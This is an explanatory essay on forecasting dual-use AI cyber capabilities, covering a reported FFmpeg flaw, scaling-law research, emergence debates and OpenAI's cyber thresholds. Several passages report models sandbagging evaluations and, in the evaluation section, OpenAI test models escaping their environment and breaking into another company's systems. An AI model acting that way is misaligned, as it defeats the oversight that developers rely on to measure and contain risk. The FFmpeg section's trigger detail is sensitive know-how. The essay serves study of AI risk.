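# Forecasting dual-use AI capabilities that arise from general improvement

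## What it means for a capability to become dual-use as a byproduct

A dual-use capability can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. The usual example in AI is finding software flaws, which can help a programmer repair them or an intruder break in. Developers build some of these capabilities deliberately, but others appear as a byproduct when a model improves generally, for example at writing code or working through long tasks. Companies, governments and researchers try to predict such capabilities before they appear.

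FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, had one such flaw for 16 years. Its decoder splits each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. An entry in the table can hold no number larger than 65,535, and the programmers used that number to mark blocks that belong to no slice. The counter that numbers the slices has no such limit. Real video needs only a handful of slices per frame, so the mismatch did no harm. But if somebody builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535, and the decoder treats an empty position as a real neighbouring block, writes outside its memory and crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw without human help. Understanding the flaw is enough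 to see both how to fix it, for instance by refusing frames with that many slices, and what file would crash someone else's video service.

Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this work. Carlini and colleagues, who work at the company, call the skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". That makes it a byproduct capability, one that appears because a model improved in general, without training aimed at it. This label rests on the developer's own account. Outsiders can seldom check it because companies usually limit what they disclose about training data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Whether a capability is a byproduct is also a matter of degree. Developers train models heavily on code, and practice at repairing programs is close to security work even if nobody intended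 it to be. Byproduct capabilities are hard to forecast because nobody plans or schedules them. Forecasters can anticipate them only by working out which abilities general progress will produce.

A shared skill need not help attackers and defenders equally. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested models on attack and repair in five software environments that had never been public, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. In 92 of 524 test intervals, the defender stopped the initial exploit but a different one then succeeded.

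### Flaws, tests and thresholds

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to make a system do something it should not. Turning a flaw into an exploit can be hard. Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit because it lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest concern about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack. Forecasters could therefore correctly predict that a model will find flaws and still miss its more dangerous ability to exploit them.

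Evaluators test such skills in artificial settings. In a capture-the-flag task, or CTF, the solver exploits a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, a model must carry out a multi-step attack, from exploring the network to taking control of it. Results in both depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompts and computing budget. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators put too little effort into elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns that developers have no common standard for elicitation, which makes their results hard to compare.

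A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer commits to specified safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's earlier definition, under which reaching the threshold means that risk would rise meaningfully under the existing safeguards, so the developer must upgrade them. Developers could instead have tied their commitments to, for example, the computing power used in training or an estimate of the risk itself. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. An estimate of risk would address the main concern directly, but it is very hard to make. According to the Forum, capability thresholds became the usual choice for cyber as a compromise between the two.

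A designation is a developer's formal decision to treat a model as having reached a capability threshold. The developer bases this decision on a body of evidence and may make it without proof. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" the ability in question for a model still in development.

### Four things a forecast can be about

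People who forecast AI capabilities may be predicting a benchmark score, a real-world ability, the date a model crosses a threshold, or the harm that follows.

A benchmark score is the easiest outcome to predict and to check, because everyone can agree afterwards whether the forecast was right. One example is the share of capture-the-flag (CTF) security challenges that the best model solves by a given month. Another is the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

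The score is supposed to represent real-world ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains how the two differ. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm in a real network. AISI could therefore conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Scores can also overstate a model's ability if its training data included solutions to public CTFs.

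When a model crosses a threshold depends on how the threshold is worded and who applies it, as well as on the model. OpenAI's cyber thresholds, High and the more severe Critical, describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes additional expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without yet meeting Google DeepMind's. A forecaster who predicted the model's abilities perfectly could still be wrong about when it would meet one of them.

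Harm is the furthest removed from general improvement. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says, "An impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability". It pictures each would-be attacker on a ladder whose rungs are money, expertise, infrastructure and access, with a gate at the height where a given harm becomes feasible. A model adds rungs, but whether an attacker reaches the gate depends on how many they already had and how many are still missing. The same model can therefore matter a great deal to a criminal group and hardly at all to a novice.

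Anterola and colleagues put this into a formula. For each route of attack, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm done by a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this product with AI and without it, summed over all routes. P is itself a product, because an attack has phases and every phase must work. Take an invented attack with five phases. If each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time; raise each phase to 90% and the figure is 59%. A modest gain in skill can thus nearly double the success rate. By the same arithmetic, a defence that blocks one phase completely brings P to zero, however good the model is at the other four.

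Anterola and colleagues then multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. They set it at 1 for public access through a company's servers. It is lower where the developer restricts access and can be higher for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards anyone can remove. They acknowledge that their input values are illustrative guesses. The structure is still useful because it shows that a benchmark score bears mainly on P, and only on part of it.

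### How a correct score can go with a wrong prediction of harm

Project Glasswing is a case where a model's score at writing exploits was a poor guide to the harm that followed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available and gave it to a group of large US organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to search their own code and open-source software for flaws. A forecaster who had predicted months earlier exactly how well the best model would score that spring would naturally have predicted more attacks too.

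*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares firms that had access to the model with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. Attackers also read disclosures, but the number of flaws they exploited did not detectably change. The share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, but this is weaker evidence because part of the fall simply reflects the larger number of disclosures.

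A test score would not have shown any of the reasons for this outcome. Attackers outside the programme had only weaker models. Defenders had the strong one and, on Mosk's reading, used it to find flaws that nobody had yet attacked. Software makers took no longer than before to fix a reported flaw, even though they had many more to fix.

If one of these were different, the same score could go with a different result. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many machines stay unpatched for some time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call this interval the patch gap and trace a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days, which are flaws that are already public. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview can build an exploit from a newly disclosed flaw in hours, which used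 to take weeks. If attackers had had the same model, each extra disclosure would have started a race between attackers building an exploit and users installing the update. Mosk could see when software makers issued fixes but not when users installed them, so the study cannot show who would have been faster. The study also does not compare AI with no AI, because the Chinese firms had other models. Those firms also worked under different disclosure rules.

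### Why anyone forecasts instead of waiting to measure

One problem with waiting to test a model until it exists, instead of forecasting what it will be able to do, is that this leaves less time to prepare. Under Anthropic's disclosure rules, up to 135 days may pass between reporting a flaw to the software's maintainer and publishing the details, and people have to check the serious reports by hand before they are sent. When the company announced Mythos Preview, the model had been searching for about a month, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Developers also need time to put their own safeguards in place, such as screening requests and answers, checking who the users are, and monitoring what the model does. Legislation is even slower. Bengio and colleagues note that a major law takes years, while models improve significantly from month to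 month.

Tests can also fall behind the models. Once models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer measures improvement. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had mostly saturated their benchmarks, so they turned to real software. AISI expects its undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the most capable models. Models can also sandbag, which means they perform worse in an evaluation than in other contexts, and Bengio and colleagues report that experimenters have observed this. A developer who waits for a measurement may find that no suitable test exists yet, and building a harder one requires guessing what the next model will be able to do.

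Finally, release is late to start worrying about these capabilities, because leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident among the company's reasons for strengthening safeguards across all stages of training.

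### Late warnings and false alarms

A forecast that leads to action can still come too late for anyone to prepare, sometimes after the capability has already arrived. It can also be a false alarm, leading people to take precautions against a capability that does not arrive or does less harm than they feared. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" between these two risks, because early action can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

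When a warning comes late, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision to release the model. If the developer had released a model like Mythos Preview straight to the public, attackers would have had it while more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. A mistaken open-weight release is also permanent, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

False alarms do more harm than they may seem to. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that delays a release may lose customers to a less careful rival. In cyber, the greater harm is probably to defenders. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from everyone, the 36 extra disclosures per firm per month would not have happened, and some of those flaws would have stayed open for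 attackers to find. For this reason, CSIS argues against restricting cyber-capable models too heavily and for making sure that defenders can use them before attackers do.

How sure a forecaster should be before sounding a warning depends on how the harm from a false alarm compares with the harm from a late warning. Let p be the probability that the capability arrives, F the loss from precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the net loss that precautions would prevent if it does arrive. Precautions are worth taking when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is above F / (F + L). If L is nine times F, they are worth taking at any probability above 10%. Two people who agree on the forecast can therefore disagree on what to do about it if they estimate F and L differently. Trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public,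 lowers F because many defenders keep the benefit.

False alarms are also hard to recognise afterwards. If a developer warns of a dangerous capability, restricts the model, and no wave of attacks follows, the warning may have been wrong or the restriction may have worked. The flat number of exploited flaws in Mosk's data is consistent with either explanation. Tests of the model can settle whether it had the capability, but not how much harm an open release would have caused.

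## Predicting abilities from model scale, 2020 to 2024

Language models learn by predicting text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss measures how badly they do it. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of 0.5. At a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text that the model has not seen in training.

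Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the average loss falls along a simple curve. If developers choose the model size well and have enough data, then

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, wherever on the curve a developer starts. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues found similar ones for the number of parameters and the amount of data, some of them holding over more than seven orders of magnitude, while the shape of the network hardly mattered.

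Developers can use such a law to plan a large training run from smaller ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how, shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI also used models with up to 1,000 times less compute to predict an ability, the share of short programming problems that GPT-4 would solve. It registered this forecast before training ended, and the forecast was mostly right. But it left out the 15 hardest problems, because the method only works where small models sometimes succeed. Those problems matter most to somebody worried about new abilities. The company acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict and said that it planned to register forecasts for more capabilities before future large training runs.

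### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, examined the gap between the two kinds of prediction. Its clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

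A model's loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly, because the loss is an average over everything in the text. If one token in a million belongs to a working exploit, a model could go from hopeless to excellent on those tokens while its average loss fell by only a few millionths. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the conditions on a particular day. They warned that harmful abilities could also appear suddenly in large models, with no sign of them in smaller ones.

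Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of such cases and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance stays near chance as training compute grows, then rises steeply. The amount of compute at which it rises depends on the model family. GPT-3 began to do arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² operations, whereas Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³.

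Flat performance across model sizes can mislead experts. With a single example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and about eight times as much training compute.

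Methods of using a model can be emergent too. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with around 10²³ operations or more. A technique that evaluators discard after testing it on a small model may therefore work well for eliciting a large model's abilities.

### Whether the jumps are real

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability as models grew resulted from how researchers scored answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L digits are right. If errors are independent, the model scores about p^L. As p rises slowly and steadily, the score stays nearly flat for a long time and then climbs sharply.

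"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability could result from how answers are scored. It scored the same GPT-3 answers in two ways. The ability to multiply two-digit numbers appeared suddenly as models grew when only perfect answers counted, but improved smoothly when the score was the number of wrong tokens. Tests with many more problems showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero but too low for a small test to detect. The paper also produced an "emergent" ability in simple image classifiers by giving credit only when a network labelled a whole set of images correctly.

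Their other main piece of evidence is that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had listed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics, both of which give each answer full marks or none. This is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because right-or-wrong scoring is very common in tests.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement, and found that on six emergent tasks the loss improved while accuracy was still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because they could not use it to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise, and because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to pick one option.

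The paper states that only some of the earlier claims of emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have such abilities. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable larger models. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

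### A task with fifty steps

The same arithmetic applies to long tasks, with steps in place of digits. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with 90% probability, the model completes the task 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about 0.5%. The table gives the results for higher per-step probabilities, along with the number of steps at which the model would complete the task half the time.

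| Reliability per step | Steps right out of 50, on average | Chance of completing all 50 | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% | 693 steps |

The same improvement in a model raises its score by 10%, from 45 to 49.5, when each step earns marks, but makes success more than a hundred times as frequent when only completed tasks count.

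For safety, the second way of counting is usually the relevant one. A model that carries out 45 steps of an attack correctly and then fails has not taken over the network. So even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the underlying skill grows smoothly, the ability to complete an attack can arrive quickly. Partial progress can also do harm, for example if the model has already copied some files or if a human expert takes over where it got stuck.

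Small tests make this worse. An evaluator who gives the 90% model 20 attempts will see no success about nine times out of ten and may conclude that it can't do the task. An attacker who can make 100 attempts without anyone noticing the failures has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

When a model improves smoothly at the individual steps of an attack, an evaluator who scores those steps could see it move from 90% to 95% and work out what the next few points would mean for whole attacks. This requires someone to have already broken the attack into steps that resemble the ones the model would actually take.

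The calculation also assumes that a model's accuracy stays constant throughout a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which uses the same formula to show how small gains in accuracy become large gains in task length, found that real models do not maintain constant accuracy and may correct their own mistakes. A model will do better than the table suggests if it corrects its errors, and worse if an early error leads to more. A forecaster therefore can't predict success on a long task just by raising reliability on short tasks to the fiftieth power.

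### Why a smoother score does not solve the problem

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that replacing all-or-nothing scoring with metrics that give partial credit is not enough to make scores predictable. Using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely the result for each question tracked training compute at each stage of calculating a score.

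The calculation begins with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. This value correlates strongly with compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of them.

Turning the logarithm back into a probability has no important effect on the correlation with compute, because larger values stay larger. The evaluator then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. This weakens the correlation, leaving only about 40% of the questions with a correlation above 0.75. Finally, the evaluator gives the model a point if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise, which weakens the correlation further.

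Rescaling makes predictions so much worse because the result then depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it splits the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly, even though the correct option still has a probability of 0.4.

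A larger model can therefore give the correct answer a higher probability and still score lower. In a hypothetical example, a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and each wrong option 0.01, so it gets the point. A larger model has learned what a plausible answer looks like. It gives the correct answer 0.04 but one tempting wrong option 0.06, so it loses the point. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, but that for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because the score on each question depends on how its own wrong options compare with its right one.

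The 2024 results partly revise the earlier paper's advice to use continuous metrics for forecasting, such as the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer and so gives partial credit. In the 2024 experiments, the Brier score tracked compute better than accuracy did, but no better than the rescaled probabilities, because it too depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. A continuous metric can change smoothly with scale and still be hard to predict. This mechanism is specific to multiple-choice tests. Writing an exploit involves no list of options, so a forecast of that ability avoids this difficulty but still faces the one with long tasks.

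### A general capability factor

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided some of these problems by predicting scores from other scores. They collected the results of 77 publicly available models from 21 families on standard benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other areas. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second weighted average that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on.

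The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%, so a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

Their forecasting method has two parts. Within a model family f, capability S grows in a straight line with the logarithm of compute C:

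S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. The score on some other task then depends on S alone, whichever family the model comes from:

score = σ(β × S + α)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that is flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near one. S is a set of three numbers, one for each component, and β is the set of their weights. The forecaster estimates α and β by fitting the curve to results from weak models, then uses the fitted curve to predict results for stronger ones.

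The method worked on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For these two, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. Predictions based on compute alone were much less accurate. Part of the improvement comes from having more models, because a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump when it is drawn from only five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute.

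Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024. That September, they checked them against 20 models released since May, including Llama 3.1-405B, which was far larger than any model they had used to fit the curves. The predictions held up well. This is better evidence than a test on models that already existed, because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit the results.

Researchers used weaker models' scores on ordinary tests to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, carrying out tasks over many rounds. Their method gave programming ability a large weight. The result is encouraging but rests on very few cases, as they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for testing on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. Other researchers later used the same idea to forecast agents' performance.

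If a few general components determine most benchmark scores, then a developer who improves a model in general also improves it, as a byproduct, at tasks nobody had in mind. But the companies that train the largest models also tend to collect more data for every skill. This alone would make the scores rise together, so the pattern doesn't prove that the extra abilities come without specific training.

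Later work has confirmed the general factor on newer and larger sets of models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79.4% for a set of frontier models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90%, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks that lean heavily towards mathematics and programming. The share depends on the choice of tests. As the study of 156 models points out, a high figure may mean that models have one general ability, or that researchers keep building tests of the same thing.

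*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number, which predicts most benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. This component is nicknamed "Claudiness" because it is common in Anthropic's Claude models. Cybersecurity work depends heavily on code, so a forecaster who relied on the single number would probably underestimate the cyber abilities of a model with this profile.

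### What later work changed

Research since 2024 mostly suggests that the older forecasts were favourable cases. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published attempts to predict task performance from loss in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They found that a straight line fitted closely, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) studied how often models solve problems when they have to write out the answer. It found that forecasts from compute were useful when the target model used up to about a hundred times as much compute as the small models. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance across a thousandfold gap, but on problems selected to suit the method.

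How well scale predicts ability seems to depend mainly on how much else varies. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even if their size or architecture differs, as long as the mix of training data stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly distinguishes controlled experiments, where accuracy often follows compute reliably, from realistic conditions, where it often doesn't. One reason is post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. It can give models that used similar amounts of compute very different abilities. Companies change both the data and the post-training from one generation to the next, so forecasters outside the company nearly always have to predict under the harder, realistic conditions.

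The most promising advance concerns the problems that OpenAI had to leave out, where small models all score near zero and there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) creates a trend by giving the models help. The help is the first part of a worked solution, the whole solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model's influence on which words the tested model chooses. Even weak models then score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help. The paper fits one curve to both model size and help, and uses it to predict how a large model would score with no help.

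One test used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict how a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would score on school mathematics problems. The larger model scored 25.9%. The new method's prediction was within 3 percentage points of that score, while an ordinary scaling law missed by 13. Across all the model families and benchmarks studied, the new method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case the ordinary law, fitted to two small models, predicted a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%.

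van Adrichem and colleagues mention dangerous capabilities as a reason for wanting such forecasts, but tested only mathematics and exam-style questions. They suggest that a hint for an agent could consist of replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. If this works for attacks on simulated networks, evaluators could use it to detect progress while the models still fail every complete attack.

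### Abilities without a benchmark

All these methods need a test of the ability in question. Estimating β and α in an observational scaling law requires models' scores on that test, some of them above chance. Hints require a verified solution to every problem, which evaluators have for old software flaws but not for undiscovered zero-days.

A model's general capability, S, does not by itself indicate when models will acquire a particular ability. Suppose that two abilities depend only on S, and that models acquire one when S reaches 2 and the other when S reaches 6. Today's best model has an S of 1, so it fails at both, and its other scores don't indicate which ability will come first or how soon. The forecaster can reasonably expect both to arrive if S keeps growing, but has no basis for a date. Even with a good test, the law only gives the expected score at a given S. To predict when a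 model will reach that S, the forecaster also has to predict how much compute developers will use and how efficiently they will use it.

Models may also have abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues observed that because a model accepts any input, its developers may not learn of an ability until somebody happens to ask for it. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Its makers had adapted the model for a single purpose, but players found that it could still discuss any subject when given the right inputs.

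## Companies set danger thresholds in advance, 2023 to 2025

Developers could not use scaling laws to predict when a model would first be able to break into a well-defended network. From 2023, the large AI companies adopted a plan that didn't require such a prediction. A company describes a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, before any of its models has it. The company tests new models for that ability and commits to certain safeguards if it appears. People often call this an if-then commitment.

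Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues set out much of the reasoning in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argued that developers could unintentionally train models with dangerous skills, and so had to look for those skills deliberately. They listed nine, including cyber-offence, which included finding flaws, writing exploits, evading detection inside a network, and inserting subtle bugs into code while working as a programming assistant.

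Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be able to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or it is misaligned, meaning it acts against its developers' intentions. Testers who follow this rule don't have to guess how many people would want to misuse the model.

Under the plan, developers would also forecast a new model's abilities before a large training run by testing earlier models and small experimental ones. They would test again at intervals during the run. If the results were worrying, they could pause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Because commercial promises would make this difficult, Shevlane and colleagues advised companies not to promise customers a particular model by a particular date, and to have other projects ready for computers left idle by a pause.

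### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) turned these ideas into company rules that December. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. The company could release a model only if its risks with safeguards were medium or below, and could develop it further only if they were high or below.

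Forecasts as well as test results could trigger these rules, because some safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the model, take a long time to build. OpenAI gave a hypothetical example in which its staff discover a better way of prompting models, update their scaling estimates, and find that a model will reach critical cyber risk by the time its training ends in six months. The company then stops training that model until it has safeguards that bring the risk down to high.

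A similar case in 2026 came with much less warning. OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra, and it based its August announcement about the model on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days.

The first framework's method for measuring safeguards was also flawed. OpenAI planned to run the same ability tests on the model before and after adding safeguards, but a model trained to refuse harmful requests will do badly on such tests even if an attacker can easily talk it out of refusing. OpenAI abandoned this method in 2025 and began to assess each safeguard separately.

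### What High and Critical mean for cyber

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has only two levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because it had not used them in its decisions.

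OpenAI classes a model as High in cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations in either of two specified ways. The Critical level also has two conditions, either of which is enough. The table compares them with the 2023 wording.

| Level and route | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High, through exploits | With tools but no human help, the model finds and demonstrates high-value exploits against hardened targets | The model automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities |
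| High, through whole operations | Given a detailed strategy, the model carries out cyber operations from start to finish without human help | The model automates operations from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets |
| Critical, through exploits | With tools but no human help, the model finds and develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels, across all software projects | The same, but in many hardened real-world critical systems |
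| Critical, through whole operations | Given only a high-level goal, the model devises and carries out novel attack strategies against hardened targets | Unchanged |

A model at the High threshold could help a criminal gang carry out far more of the attacks it already knows how to run. At the Critical threshold, the model could devise a new attack after the gang had only named a target.

The 2025 changes made both levels easier to reach, at least on paper. One level now requires a model to break many important systems, which a tester can demonstrate, instead of all software, which no test could have covered. The High level had referred to high-value exploits, and OpenAI's 2023 example was one that takes over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything. It now refers to operationally relevant vulnerabilities, which can be much more ordinary.

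*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also points out that a model might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. OpenAI could still designate such a model as High, since the framework gives automation only as an example of how a model might remove bottlenecks. But the wording doesn't clearly require OpenAI to do so.

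### What each level requires

Before OpenAI releases a model with High cyber capability, it must have safeguards against misuse. It could have the model refuse dangerous requests, monitor for people who get around the refusals, or give access only to trusted users. OpenAI must also protect the model from theft while developing it, for example by restricting which employees can access it and having outside auditors check its security.

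High cyber capability also calls for safeguards against the model itself before the company uses it internally at large scale. OpenAI reasons that a model able to break out of its test environment or defeat monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The safeguards could include limiting the model's internet access, having another AI monitor its actions, and requiring human approval for some actions.

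OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The framework doesn't specify those safeguards. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

That expectation was wrong. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and by then it suspected that Astra was Critical. It had tightened its security and paused some of the work on Astra, but it had to decide much of its response after the model had probably crossed the threshold. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to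 produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework for this.

### How OpenAI chooses risks and makes decisions

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluators can build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
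- **Severe:** the harm would reach OpenAI's definition of severe.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or as cheaply with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly repair it.

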